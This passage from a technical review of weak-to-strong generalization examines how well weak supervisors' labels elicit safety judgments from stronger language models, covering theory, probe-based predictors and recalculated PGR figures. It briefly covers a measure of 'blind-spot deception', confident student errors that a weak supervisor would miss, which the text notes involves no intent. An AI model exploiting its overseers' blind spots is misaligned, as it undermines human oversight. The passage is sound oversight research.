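Ordinary training on the weak labels follows. Suppose the student starts inside a region around v*, where its cosine with v* is at least τ. The theorem says that its expected squared distance from v* is then at most a weighted average of 2 − 2τ, the value at the region's edge, and an error floor:

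7δG/μ + 2φ²/μ²

The weight shifts toward the floor as training continues. δ sets the step size, G bounds the size of the gradients, and μ measures how sharply the loss rises as the student moves away from v*. Smaller steps reduce the left-hand term. The right-hand term depends on the supervisor's systematic errors, so more labels from the same supervisor don't lower it.

The theorem supports weak-to-strong generalization less than it seems to. If the supervisor is also inside the region, the proof's inequality implies that the supervisor's squared distance is at most φ²/μ², which is half the bias term in the student's floor. The bound can therefore guarantee an improvement only over a supervisor outside the region. The region the proof guarantees is also tiny, reaching 0.6 to 6.1 degrees from v*, depending on which of the researchers' three worked-out functions is used.

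Their simulations are more encouraging, and the usable region extends to about 50 degrees. Students that started with a cosine of 0.7 or more soon beat their supervisor, while one that started at 0.1 never did. With much longer training, the successful students' error drifted back toward the supervisor's, as it had for Burns and colleagues' students. Yao and colleagues also found that real language models began to beat their supervisors only after a certain amount of pretraining.

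### Knowing the subspace but not the direction

The student in Awano and Suzuki's theory starts from random directions within the s-dimensional subspace that pretraining has identified. The typical cosine between such a direction and the target is about 1/√s, or 0.09 when s is 128. In the full space of 1,024 dimensions, it would be about 0.03. Training repeatedly multiplies this initial alignment, so a student that starts with the larger value needs much less training time.

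The proof requires the cosine between each unit in the weak model and the target to be within about 1/√s of 1. It also requires nearly all the training inputs to lie in the right subspace, which Awano and Suzuki justify by having the strong model generate those inputs. Finally, it requires them to apply a nonlinear transformation to the weak model's scores before training on those scores.

The target function must also be even, meaning that it gives the same reward at equal distances on either side of zero. This requirement doesn't suit harm well, because if one end of the direction is "very harmful" and the other "very harmless," an even function gives both the same score. The result is therefore better evidence about how training can find the direction than about how it learns which end to avoid.

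Awano and Suzuki report that weak supervision preserves the student's other abilities, while standard fine-tuning on the target task can overwrite them. But the standard fine-tuning in their comparison also uses inputs spread over the whole space. The advantage comes largely from where the inputs lie and how the scores are transformed, so a developer with correct labels might get the same benefit by using the same inputs as weak supervision.

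### What happens to a weakly represented safety concept

The two theories differ on how much weak labels can help when pretraining represents a safety concept poorly. In Yao and colleagues' model, this can happen in two ways. If λ is too small, principal component analysis returns mostly noise, although more unlabeled data lowers the λ required. If ρ is too small, pretraining has produced a clear direction for something other than the concept, and more data of the same kind would only locate that wrong direction more precisely.

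The two-concept example with b = 1.5 has this second problem. Tone has a variance of 2.25 and truth a variance of 1, so principal component analysis picks tone, and ρ is 0. The weak labels then determine only which end of the tone direction the student should treat as "true." Ordinary logistic regression still recovers truth in this example because the labels correlate linearly with it, whereas Yao and colleagues chose the function f in their theory to remove any such correlation. Since linear probes can detect harm from activations fairly well, the theory may be too pessimistic about overt harm. It could be more realistic for subtler concepts that no probe detects well.

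In Awano and Suzuki's model, a concept is poorly represented if pretraining has confined it only to a subspace of large dimension s. Training on weak labels can still find the concept, but the number of steps grows as s^(3/2), so a subspace with four times the dimension takes about eight times as many. The supervisor must also be more accurate as s grows. Ignoring constants, its direction must be within about 24 degrees of the target when s is 128 and within about 17 degrees when s is 512. A simple linear classifier on evenly spread data is wrong a quarter of the time if its direction is off by 45 degrees. The less pretraining has narrowed down a concept, the better the supervisor has to be, which is the reverse of what a developer would want for harms that people struggle to judge.

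## Whether probe accuracy predicts weak-to-strong success

Developers would like to know in advance which safety traits weak labels will recover. If the elicitation argument is right, a linear probe trained on correct labels should help them predict this. The more accurately the probe detects a concept from the strong model's activations, the better weak labels should recover that concept. Burns et al. and Yao et al. have both compared probe accuracy with the results of training on weak labels.

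### Probing before and after weak training

Burns and colleagues probed their strong model's final activations, which it normally uses to predict the next token. On a subset of their language benchmarks, linear probes trained on correct labels averaged 72% accuracy, compared with 82% for full fine-tuning, so the activations contained only part of the answer in linear form.

They then fine-tuned the model on weak labels, froze it, and trained a new probe on correct labels. This probe reached 78%, which closed six points of the ten-point gap. Only the model's weights differed between the two probes, so the weak training must have made right answers easier to separate from wrong ones in the activations, even though many of the weak labels were wrong.

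The student's own accuracy was noticeably lower than the probe's 78%, so after weak training the right answer could be read more accurately from its activations than from its output. Burns and colleagues compare this to a finding by Kirichenko and colleagues that models fine-tuned on misleading data can give very biased answers and still represent the intended concept well. Burns's team suggests using weak labels to make a concept's representation more linear, then finding the concept with probe-based methods.

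Awano and Suzuki take the result as a sign that weak training makes existing concepts more prominent. *Explanation, Debate, Align* (2024) also reports that probes improved on every concept it tested after weak-to-strong training. But the six-point gain could have other explanations. Labels that are usually right can teach a model something new. Or the concept may already have been linear in the middle layers, where truth probes often do best, and weak training may only have carried it through to the end of the network. A useful control would be to fine-tune on the same inputs with shuffled labels and then train the same probe, which would show how much of the gain depended on the content of the labels.

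A probe on the final activations before training can underestimate the accuracy the model will reach after training. The size of the underestimate may also vary between concepts, which an average over tasks would hide.

### Hundreds of checkpoints

In Yao and colleagues' theory, a student outperforms its supervisor only if pretraining has brought it close enough to the right concept. To test this on real models, they trained students from 154 checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B and 317 checkpoints of OLMo-7B, using supervisors with about a billion parameters, such as Pythia-1B and OLMo-1B. They used two datasets of preferences, one for harmless replies and one for helpful replies. Each student was trained for one pass over 4,000 weakly labeled examples. They also trained a probe on each checkpoint's final layer, using correct labels.

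Students from roughly the first 15 Pythia checkpoints failed to beat their supervisor. Student accuracy rose across later checkpoints and then leveled off, and probe accuracy followed a similar curve. The table shows how well probe accuracy and pretraining loss (the model's error at predicting text) each predicted student accuracy. R² is the share of the variation in student accuracy that a straight line accounts for. The rank correlation depends only on how the checkpoints rank on each measure, and for loss it should be negative because lower loss is better.

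| Model and preference data | R², probe | R², loss | Rank correlation, probe | Rank correlation, loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, harmlessness | 0.90 | 0.26 | 0.76 | −0.62 |
| Pythia, helpfulness | 0.66 | 0.37 | 0.60 | −0.51 |
| OLMo, harmlessness | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.39 | −0.47 |
| OLMo, helpfulness | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.66 | −0.49 |

Yao and colleagues conclude that probes predict success substantially better than loss does, but this holds for both R² and rank correlation only in Pythia. For OLMo, loss has a slightly higher R² on helpfulness and a stronger rank correlation on harmlessness. The large difference in R² for Pythia on harmlessness may be partly an artifact, because pretraining loss usually drops quickly and then falls slowly, so a straight line fits it badly. The rank correlations, which don't assume a straight line, are much closer.

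The plotted correlations cover only the first 50 checkpoints, when almost everything about a model is improving. Pythia's developers saved checkpoints most densely early in training, so 11 of those 50 come from the first 512 of 143,000 steps. General improvement over these checkpoints can by itself produce a high R². Suppose that 25 checkpoints do badly on both the probe and the weak-to-strong test, and 25 do well on both. Within each group the two scores are unrelated, and the gap between the groups is nine times the typical variation inside them. R² would then be about 0.91 and the rank correlation 0.75, very close to the Pythia harmlessness results. The real checkpoints probably improved more gradually, but the example shows that R² can reach 0.90 even if probe accuracy doesn't distinguish one competent model from another.

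Other measures that rise early and then level off would probably correlate with student accuracy too. Typo detection followed that pattern in Qian and colleagues' checkpoints, though it presumably doesn't explain how a student learns harmlessness. Yao and colleagues report a p-value of about 10⁻²⁵ for Pythia on harmlessness, but this treats 50 snapshots of one training run as 50 independent models. A better test would be whether student accuracy jumps when probe accuracy jumps between neighboring checkpoints, or whether the correlation holds among the later checkpoints, where both measures fluctuate. Those later checkpoints are also closer to the models developers use.

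### Whether the student was itself a probe

Yao and colleagues' paper is inconsistent about how they trained the students. The main text mentions a linear head on a "frozen backbone," which would make each student a linear probe trained on weak labels. The appendix describes fine-tuning and calls weak-to-strong training a non-linear kind of probing. The learning rate, 10⁻⁵, is the one Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman (2025) used to fine-tune a whole 7-billion-parameter model in *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, and a hundredth of the one Burns and colleagues used for linear probes. Full fine-tuning therefore seems more likely.

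If the backbone was frozen, the study compared two linear classifiers on the same model, one trained on weak labels and the other on correct labels, so a strong correlation would be unsurprising. According to *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026), a network's test accuracy and probe accuracy match when training barely changes its features and differ when it learns new features.

A study of students with frozen weights would still be somewhat useful, because when Burns and colleagues trained only linear probes, the results followed much the same trends as full fine-tuning, though with lower accuracy. But such a study couldn't show whether probe accuracy predicts how much full training will elicit, including the part of a concept that no probe detects before training.

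Even with full fine-tuning, the probe and the student could rely on the same shortcut. For example, if preferred replies in the harmlessness data tend to begin with an apology, both could score well by detecting apologies. Their scores would then rise together as the model got better at recognizing apologies, whether or not it represented harm.

### Comparing concepts instead of checkpoints

The elicitation argument requires a comparison between concepts within one model. A developer with a finished model wants to know whether weak labels will recover, say, privacy as well as they recover violence, and a correlation across checkpoints doesn't show this.

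Suppose that between an early checkpoint and a late one, probe accuracy rises from 70% to 80% for violence and from 80% to 90% for privacy. Student accuracy rises from 65% to 75% for violence and from 60% to 70% for privacy. For each concept, probe and student accuracy both rise by ten points. But at both checkpoints the student is less accurate on privacy than on violence, even though the probe is more accurate on privacy.

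The earlier example with truth and tone shows how this could happen. A probe trained on correct labels classifies every statement correctly whether tone's strength is 1 or 1.5, but a student trained briefly on weak labels follows truth only when tone's strength is 1. Ordinary probe accuracy measures how well the model represents truth but doesn't account for the strength of competing features such as tone.

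Probe accuracy also doesn't account for the supervisor's errors. In Burns and colleagues' experiment on science questions, students did much better than their labels only when the errors in those labels were random rather than patterned. A probe trained on correct labels would have had the same accuracy in both cases, so it would not have predicted the difference.

The answer may also depend on how researchers measure success. For example, the DINO vision model with the better probe was the more accurate student but had the lower PGR (the share of the performance gap that a student recovers). Yao and colleagues' correlations concern student accuracy. The strong ceiling can also rise during pretraining, so PGR may not have increased with accuracy.

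Burns and colleagues nearly had the data to compare concepts, since they tested 22 language benchmarks, including four on ethics. But they give the figures of 72%, 78% and 82% only as averages, and their charts of individual benchmarks omit the names. They list as an open question why their results were good on these benchmarks but poor on ChatGPT preferences.

A direct test would use one strong model and a dozen or more concepts, with weak labels that are equally accurate and have similar kinds of error for every concept. Researchers would measure probe accuracy before training, then check whether the concepts with better probes had higher PGR. They should also probe for features the model might learn instead, such as tone, because the difference in probe accuracy between the concept and such a feature might predict success better than either accuracy alone.

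### Adding the supervisor to the prediction

Xue and colleagues developed a predictor that uses the activations of both models. They take n inputs and compute the dot product of the activations for every pair, after discarding the directions in which activations vary least. This gives an n × n matrix K of similarities for each model. They then calculate

P = (K/n)(K/n + βI)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix and β represents how strongly training discourages large weights. Multiplying a list of n labels by P leaves roughly the part of the labels that the model can learn. If β is 0.1, a pattern with strength 1 in the activations keeps 91% of its size, and a pattern with strength 0.01 keeps only 9%.

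Let P_w be this matrix for the weak model, P_s the matrix for the strong one, and y the correct labels. Then (I − P_w)y is approximately the part of y that the supervisor gets wrong, and P_s(I − P_w)y is the part of that error which the strong model can learn. Xue and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the average squared difference between the student's predictions and the strong ceiling's is approximately

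‖P_s(I − P_w)y‖² / n

As in Li and Cai's theory, the student copies an error only to the extent that its own activations can express it.

Their worked example shows why a perfect probe score may not be enough. The numerical label y has mean 0 and variance 1, and the strong model represents it exactly. The weak model represents only a noisy mixture, √η·y + √(1 − η)·ζ, where ζ is unrelated to y and has the same variance. If η is 0.6, the weak model's average squared error is 0.4, of which 0.16 comes from underestimating y and 0.24 from responding to ζ. The student inherits the 0.16 because it represents y. It has no lasting representation of ζ, so it doesn't repeat the 0.24 on new inputs, even though it fitted the weak labels almost perfectly during training.

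In general, the weak model's error is 1 − η and the student's is (1 − η)². Suppose the strong model represents three concepts perfectly, and the weak model represents each with a different value of η. PGR here is the share of the weak model's squared error that the student removes, since the ceiling's error is close to zero.

| η | Weak model's error | Student's error | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 90% |
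| 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 60% |
| 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.49 | 30% |

A probe on the strong model would score equally well on all three concepts, but weak labels would recover three times as much of the performance gap for the first as for the last. Weak labels might therefore be less effective at eliciting safety traits that supervisors understand poorly, however well the strong model represents them.

In practice the correct labels are often missing, so Xue and colleagues replace the formula with ‖P_s(I − P_w)‖, the largest factor by which that combined matrix can stretch any list of labels. They tested it by keeping the strong model fixed and varying the weak one. On two ethics datasets, Justice and Commonsense, 22 weak embedding models supervised a stronger one. On science questions, product reviews and reading comprehension, 28 small language models supervised Qwen-7B. A third set of experiments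 used 150 small models that predict properties of molecules. Within each dataset, the strong model tended to perform better after weak supervision when this value was lower.

For Qwen-7B, they fine-tuned the whole model and reported the predictor's result with the best settings for each dataset. Finding those settings requires correct labels, so the test wasn't completely label-free, although even the worst settings gave a correlation of about 0.6. They also found that the predictor forecast weak-to-strong success better than the weak model's size did. A comparison with the weak model's accuracy would have been more informative, because a more accurate supervisor should usually produce a better student.

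Within each dataset, the strong model and the task stayed the same, so the strong model's probe accuracy was constant and could not have explained any of the differences between students.

The label-free predictor can't compare concepts either, because its formula uses only the inputs and the two models. If a developer labels the same 1,000 conversations once for violence and once for privacy, both sets of labels get the same value. The version that includes the correct labels, y, can distinguish them, but the developer doesn't have those labels. Xue and colleagues suggest computing the predictor from activations specific to a topic such as honesty, which might give each concept its own value, but they leave this to future work.

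### Whether the direction stays the same

Another alternative to probe accuracy comes from *How are linear representations learned?* (2026), which measures whether a concept has the same direction in different contexts. For harm, a researcher could subtract the average activation for harmless examples from the average for harmful ones, first in ordinary conversation and then in computer code. If the two differences are u₁ and u₂, the score is their cosine:

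α = u₁·u₂ / (‖u₁‖ ‖u₂‖)

Under mild assumptions, α largely determines how much accuracy a probe loses when it is trained in one context and tested in the other. High accuracy in the first context doesn't guarantee a high α. In Bürger and colleagues' account of negation, for example, a probe can classify affirmative sentences perfectly even when α between affirmative and negated sentences is zero.

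This could matter for weak supervision because people will probably give their most reliable labels on easy cases and rely on the student for hard ones. If the harm direction changes between easy and hard cases, a probe score from the easy cases could greatly overstate performance on the hard ones. The existing result covers only how probes transfer, so comparing α with PGR across several concepts would show whether α also predicts how well training on weak labels works.

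## Recovered performance on safety traits and how far to trust it

Weak labels seem to recover less of a strong model's ability to judge safety than of its ability to do ordinary tasks. But the evidence is a few PGR figures from different models and methods, and some of them change a great deal when recalculated from the published scores.

### The published figures

The evidence for this contrast comes mostly from Burns and colleagues. On language benchmarks, their largest students often had a PGR above 0.5. On the ChatGPT preference data, which covers much more than safety, PGR was usually about 0.1 and almost never above 0.2, even when the supervisor wasn't much smaller than the student. PGR was also close to zero on chess puzzles, which have nothing to do with safety, when the supervisors were smallest.

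The four benchmarks from ETHICS, a collection of moral judgments about justice, duty, virtue and well-being, could have provided a fairer comparison, but the published charts don't name them. EleutherAI, an open-source AI research group, repeated the experiment with Qwen1.5 0.5B supervising Llama 3 8B and found a positive PGR on 21 datasets. But on three of the four ETHICS datasets, the supervisor, the student and the ceiling all had an AUROC above 0.999, which left almost no gap to recover. Near-perfect moral judgment is surprising in a model with half a billion parameters, and the format of the examples may have revealed the answers.

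Ye, Xiao and Hui (2024), in *A Pilot Study of Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Safety, Toxicity, and Legal Reasoning*, tested a safety trait directly. They trained GPT-2 small to tell unsafe prompts from safe ones, then used its labels to train GPT-2 medium, which is about three times as large. The supervisor scored 72.5%, the student 75.0% and the ceiling 86.3%, for a PGR of 0.18. Both models are tiny, and the paper gives no error bars. The unsafe prompts came from two existing collections of harmful requests, while ChatGPT wrote the safe ones, so a classifier could have learned to detect differences in writing style instead of safety.

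*When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) provides the best comparison so far because it uses the same models and methods for harmlessness and helpfulness. The researchers trained reward models on three datasets for each trait. The harmlessness datasets were Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons, PKU-SafeRLHF (in which the preferred response is the safer one) and RAIL, which rates responses on several responsible-AI criteria. A 1-billion-parameter Llama model supervised an 8-billion-parameter Llama student, and a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model supervised an 8-billion-parameter Qwen student. The researchers tested each student on the dataset it was trained on and on the other two for the same trait. They also tried representation anchoring, which keeps the student's activations close to those of the pretrained model.

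Their PGR varies so much between datasets that a simple average is nearly useless. The table below instead pools their results by dividing the students' total gain by the total gap between supervisors and ceilings.

| Task | Source | PGR, standard method | PGR, best variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language benchmarks, largest student and smallest supervisor | Burns and colleagues | about 0.25 | nearly 0.8 (confidence loss) |
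| ChatGPT preferences | Burns and colleagues | about 0.1 | 0.3 to 0.4 (generative fine-tuning, and stopping at peak accuracy) |
| Chat preferences | Wen and colleagues | 0.23 (best of four tuned methods) | 0.97 (found by AI agents) |
| Unsafe prompts | Ye and colleagues | 0.18 | 0.17 (several supervisors voting) |
| Toxicity of generated text | Ye and colleagues | 0.63 (recalculated) | none tested |
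| Harmlessness, same dataset | Le and colleagues | 0.95 | 1.23 (anchoring) |
| Harmlessness, other datasets | Le and colleagues | 0.63 | about 0.75 (anchoring) |
| Helpfulness, same dataset | Le and colleagues | 0.24 | about 0.9 (anchoring) |
| Helpfulness, other datasets | Le and colleagues | 0.71 | about 1.06 (anchoring) |

Taken at face value, the table doesn't show that recovery is generally worse for safety traits. Standard training has its two lowest figures on ChatGPT preferences and unsafe prompts, but its highest on harmlessness. Students also recovered far more of the gap for harmlessness than for helpfulness on the dataset they were trained on.

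The confidence loss also looks less impressive in EleutherAI's experiments, where it beat ordinary training on 16 of 21 datasets but the average improvement wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.135). The 0.8 in the table was measured at the widest gap between student and supervisor, so it is a poor benchmark for safety results from small models.

### Properties that no label describes

*Generalizing Trust* covers fairness, robustness and privacy, mostly with a 14-million-parameter Pythia model supervising a 410-million-parameter one. It checks whether the student does better than its supervisor and the ceiling does better than the student, but doesn't report PGR. With extra training for each property, fairness and robustness improve from supervisor to student, but privacy doesn't. The detailed figures come from a 2024 preprint, and the 2026 conference version reaches the same conclusions.

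To measure privacy, the researchers gave each model the beginning of an email from its training data and checked how much of the rest it reproduced. The supervisor reproduced 18% and the student 45%. They then trained the supervisor with differential privacy, which limits how much any single example can affect the model. This reduced the supervisor's figure to 14% but the student's only to 44%. Training the student with differential privacy too reduced its figure to 26%, still well above the supervisor's.

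PGR makes no sense here because the ceiling was no better than the supervisor. The supervisor reproduced 18% of the text and the student 45%. If the ceiling had reproduced 50%, the student's PGR would be (45 − 18)/(50 − 18), or 0.84, even though it leaked far more than its supervisor.

Leakage also isn't a property of the text that a label could identify. The label "harmful" describes an answer, so the student could learn what harmful answers have in common. Whether a model can recite an email depends on what its weights memorized during training, which the text of the email doesn't reveal. A student could recognize private information perfectly and still leak it. Larger models also tend to memorize more. The privacy result therefore provides very little evidence about whether weak labels could teach a student to flag answers that violate someone's privacy.

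Fairness has a similar problem. The task was to predict from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and unfairness was the difference between how often the model predicted a high income for men and for women. This difference depends on all the predictions together, so no single label is fair or unfair. Students trained on a fairer supervisor's labels alone became fairer, but no fairer than the supervisor. They surpassed it when a fairness term was added to their training, which gave them the criterion directly instead of leaving them to infer it from the labels.

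Robustness is closer to an ordinary skill than recognizing harm is, because it concerns how reliably a model performs a task. Tests of robustness show some weak-to-strong generalization. When film reviews were rewritten in unusual styles, such as with Shakespearean vocabulary, students classified their sentiment more accurately than their supervisors did, by 75% to 72% in one condition. On text altered to cause mistakes, students beat their supervisors under ordinary training, but not after adversarial training had raised the supervisor's accuracy from 71% to 78%. Training the student adversarially too restored its advantage over a supervisor with 14 million parameters, but not over one with 70 million.

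### When the ratio misleads

One entry in the table differs from the published figure because of an arithmetic slip. Ye and colleagues trained models to continue sentences and scored the average toxicity of the text with an automatic tool. The supervisor scored 0.259, the student 0.222 and the ceiling 0.200, where lower is better. By their own formula, PGR is

(0.222 − 0.259) / (0.200 − 0.259) = 0.63

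The printed figure, 0.373, is the share of the gap that the student failed to recover. Correcting this makes recovery look much better for toxicity than for unsafe prompts, but the two tasks aren't really comparable. A student that wrote bland sentences would get a good toxicity score even if it couldn't recognize toxic ones.

PGR can also fall when the student improves. This happened when they tried to improve the safety labels by training several supervisors on different samples of the data and combining their votes. The supervisor's score rose from 72.5% to 73.1% and the student's from 75.0% to 75.4%, but PGR fell from 0.181 to 0.174 because the supervisor had improved more. The drop is trivial, since another tenth of a point for the student would have prevented it. Still, a developer who chose methods by PGR alone would reject the method that produced the better student.

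The ratio is least reliable when the supervisor and the ceiling are close together. These are Le and colleagues' harmlessness results for standard training, with each model tested on the dataset it was trained on:

| Student | Dataset | Supervisor | Student accuracy | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Anthropic | 70.02% | 73.11% | 72.54% | 1.23 |
| Llama | PKU-SafeRLHF | 85.92% | 90.83% | 89.28% | 1.46 |
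| Llama | RAIL | 89.21% | 90.24% | 91.06% | 0.56 |
| Qwen | Anthropic | 71.80% | 73.28% | 72.72% | 1.61 |
| Qwen | PKU-SafeRLHF | 87.97% | 88.79% | 88.05% | 10.25 |
| Qwen | RAIL | 89.31% | 88.80% | 91.98% | −0.19 |

For Qwen on PKU-SafeRLHF, the ceiling is 0.08 percentage points above the supervisor, a difference of one comparison in a test set of 1,222. With the confidence loss, the student got about 15 more comparisons right than its supervisor, and the paper reports a PGR of 1,537.5%. If the ceiling had made one more mistake, the gap would have been zero and PGR undefined.

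The accuracies varied by 0.2 to 0.8 points between training runs, which is a lot compared with the six gaps, none of which exceeds 3.4 points. The paper describes the accuracies as averages over three runs, but all twelve figures for PKU-SafeRLHF (six from each model family, including the other training methods) match whole numbers of correct comparisons. Averages of three runs would usually fall between whole numbers, so these figures may come from single runs, which would make them noisier than averages.

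The way researchers combine the six figures matters just as much. The mean is 2.49, the median 1.34 and the pooled value 0.95. All three are higher than the corresponding figures for helpfulness (0.33, 0.53 and 0.24), so the ranking doesn't depend on this choice. Burns and colleagues report medians across tasks, which partly protects their results from a single tiny gap.

PGR also depends on whether it is calculated from accuracy or AUROC. Suppose that a classifier's scores for harmful and harmless answers form two bell curves of equal width. Accuracies of 70%, 75% and 90% then correspond to AUROCs of about 0.77, 0.83 and 0.965, so PGR is 0.25 using accuracy and 0.30 using AUROC. EleutherAI used AUROC and Burns and colleagues used accuracy, so small differences between their figures mean little.

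### A ceiling that isn't a ceiling

Four of the six students in the table scored above their ceilings. This can happen by chance, or because a supervisor's probabilities are easier to learn from than the yes-or-no choices of individual raters. For PKU-SafeRLHF, though, the ceiling is clearly too low.

Le and colleagues also tested models on datasets they had not been trained on. The Llama model matched 89.28% of PKU-SafeRLHF's test labels after training on that dataset's correct labels, but 96.48% after training on correct RAIL labels. Even the small Llama supervisor, trained on fewer than 4,000 RAIL examples, matched 93.62%. Qwen matched 88.05% after training on PKU-SafeRLHF and 95.34% after training on RAIL. The strong models could therefore do at least seven points better on PKU-SafeRLHF than their supposed ceilings.

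Using the higher scores as the ceilings changes the results considerably:

- For Llama on PKU-SafeRLHF, PGR falls from 1.46 to 0.46.
- For Qwen on PKU-SafeRLHF, it falls from 10.25 to 0.11.
- Pooled over all six harmlessness experiments, it falls from 0.95 to 0.42.

None of the helpfulness ceilings has this problem, so the pooled figure for helpfulness stays at 0.24. Harmlessness still has an advantage over helpfulness, but a much smaller one. Something about training on PKU-SafeRLHF seems to have limited the models' performance. The models may have overfit during three passes over the data, or the training labels may have contained more errors than the test labels.

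The same thing could be happening unnoticed in other studies. A ceiling estimated from one training run on one dataset is only a lower limit on what the strong model can do, and most studies have no second dataset to check that estimate against.

### Noise in the test labels

People often disagree about which of two responses is more harmful, so some of the "correct" labels used for testing must be wrong. If these errors are random, they don't change PGR, so they can't explain why it is so low on preference data.

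Suppose the test label is wrong for a random fraction η of the examples, and a model's true accuracy is a. With two possible answers, the model matches the label when both are right, which happens (1 − η)a of the time, and when both are wrong, which happens η(1 − a) of the time. Its measured accuracy is therefore

η(1 − a) + (1 − η)a = η + (1 − 2η)a

The supervisor, the student and the ceiling all go through the same transformation. The added η disappears in the subtractions, and the factor (1 − 2η) disappears in the division. For η = 0.2:

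| | True accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Student | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Ceiling | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| PGR | 0.05/0.20 = 0.25 | 0.03/0.12 = 0.25 |

Random noise makes PGR harder to measure. If the student and the supervisor give different answers on 15% of 1,000 test examples, the standard error of the difference in their accuracy is about 1.2 points, with or without noise. But noise shrinks the difference from 5 points to 3. Even if the ceiling were known exactly, the standard error of PGR would rise from 0.06 to 0.10, and researchers would need almost three times as many test examples to compensate.

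Le and colleagues don't report how often annotators agreed on the harmlessness datasets, but the accuracies they report limit how much random noise the labels can contain. If a share η of the labels are random errors, even a perfect model can match only 1 − η of them. Since one model matched 96.5% of the PKU-SafeRLHF labels, no more than about 3.5% of them can be random errors. The limit is about 8% for RAIL and about 27% for Anthropic's comparisons, on which no model got above 73.4%. Two annotators who each made random errors at that last rate, independently, would agree on only 61% of comparisons. The true error rate is probably lower, because the models surely make some mistakes.

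Noise could therefore matter most in Anthropic's dataset. If a quarter of its test labels were wrong, the true gap between the Llama supervisor and its ceiling would be 5 points, not the measured 2.5. Testing only on comparisons where annotators agree, as Kundu and colleagues did, avoids most of this uncertainty.

### Errors that bias PGR

Test labels can also be wrong in patterned ways. For example, annotators may overlook harm in a politely worded response, and the supervisor may make the same mistake because it learned from similar annotators. Let q be the share of mislabeled examples on which a model gives the same wrong answer as the label. The model's measured accuracy is then

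a + η(2q − 1)

Suppose that 5% of the test labels are wrong, and that the supervisor makes the same mistake on all of these examples, the student on 60% and the ceiling on 20%. The supervisor's measured accuracy rises from 0.70 to 0.75, the student's rises from 0.75 to 0.76, and the ceiling's falls from 0.90 to 0.87. The student is as good as before, but PGR drops from 0.25 to 0.08 because the test counts the supervisor's mistakes on these examples as correct and the student's correct answers as errors.

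The ceiling model trains on the annotators' labels, so it may learn their mistakes too. If it repeated all of them, its measured accuracy would be 0.95 and PGR would fall further, to 0.05. In both cases, the annotators' mistakes make weak labels seem less effective than they are.

Errors in the labels used to train the ceiling can have the opposite effect. If they hold a model at 0.80 when it could reach 0.90, the measured gap halves and PGR doubles from 0.25 to 0.50. Overfitting and any other flaw in training the ceiling have the same effect. The PKU-SafeRLHF results probably have this bias.

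For the ChatGPT preference data, nobody outside OpenAI can tell which bias is larger. Random disagreement between raters can't explain a PGR of about 0.1. Mistakes that the test labels share with the supervisor could explain part of the low PGR, and researchers could test this by having more careful raters relabel a few hundred of the test examples on which the student and the supervisor disagree. If the ceiling was too low, the true PGR is lower than 0.1.

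### Unfamiliar harms

Developers will use a harm classifier on conversations unlike those it was trained on, so recovery on other datasets is arguably the more important result. Pooled PGR for harmlessness falls from 0.95 on the training dataset to 0.63 on the others, so what students learn from weak labels seems to transfer poorly.

Most of the difficulty, however, comes from differences between the datasets rather than from weak labels. Le and colleagues compared each student with a strong model trained on correct labels from the dataset used for testing. Students trained in the standard way were 6.4 points worse on average across harmlessness and helpfulness. Strong models trained on correct labels from the students' training dataset were 5.2 points worse, so weak labels accounted for only about 1.2 points.

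Representation anchoring removed most of that remainder. It trains the student to minimize

L = L_weak + λD

where L_weak is the usual penalty for disagreeing with the weak labels. D is the average squared distance between the student's activations and those of a frozen copy of the pretrained model, measured at the final layer over the tokens of the response. The researchers set λ to 0.0001, because larger values prevented the student from adapting to the task. The cost of weak labels on unfamiliar datasets fell from 1.15 points to 0.23.

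This gives some support to the elicitation argument, because if weak labels mainly select something the pretrained model already represents, a student should benefit from keeping its representations intact. Penalizing changes in the weights also helped, but less consistently. The researchers then trained linear probes on correct helpfulness labels, using the activations of Llama students that had learned from weak labels. The probes reached 75.2% with anchoring and 71.1% without it. But the researchers didn't probe the pretrained model, so it isn't clear whether anchoring preserved information that ordinary training destroys or helped the student learn something new. On unfamiliar datasets, anchoring also helped less with harmlessness, where it raised pooled PGR from 0.63 to about 0.75, than with helpfulness, where it raised it from 0.71 to about 1.06.

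Supervisors may also have to label data that is unfamiliar to them. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, trained AlexNet on ordinary photographs and then had it label images corrupted in one of 19 ways. For 11 of the 19 corruptions, the stronger vision model trained on these labels did worse than AlexNet.

They also ran a version more relevant to safety, in which a model trained on helpfulness comparisons labeled harmlessness comparisons. As a remedy, they train several supervisors and let the student learn how much weight to give each one. They report a 33% improvement over the best alternative across two preference-alignment tests, including this one. But they measured how often GPT-4o preferred the student's responses, so the result can't be compared with the PGR figures.

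PGR also counts every mistake equally, whether or not it could have been predicted. Osooli, Batool and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, measured how often a student's errors were confident ones in cases where the supervisor was nearly undecided. They call this "blind-spot deception," although the measure doesn't involve intent to deceive. In tests on PKU-SafeRLHF and on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, these errors were most strongly associated with how much the student's confidence varied. Two students with the same PGR could differ greatly in how many such errors they make. The confidence loss might increase the number of these errors while raising PGR, because it pushes students away from uncertain answers.

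### How much of the shortfall survives

Standard training on weak labels recovers little of the performance gap on general preference data. Burns and colleagues found a PGR of about 0.1, Wen and colleagues got 0.23 at best, and Le and colleagues' pooled helpfulness results give 0.24. These groups used different models and datasets, and random noise in the test labels can't explain figures this low.

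It is much less clear that safety makes the problem worse. Wen and colleagues' standard methods mostly had a PGR of around 0.2 on checking mathematics and code and on chat preferences. The one direct measurement for unsafe prompts, 0.18, is about the same, but it comes from a single pair of very small models. Harmlessness has a PGR of 0.42 even with the higher PKU-SafeRLHF ceilings. Measured in accuracy points with those ceilings, however, harmlessness does worse than helpfulness. Weak labels lowered students' accuracy by an average of 2.5 points on harmlessness and 1.9 on helpfulness, because the harmlessness gaps are larger. The sign of the difference depends on the measure, so there probably isn't a large difference to explain in these datasets.

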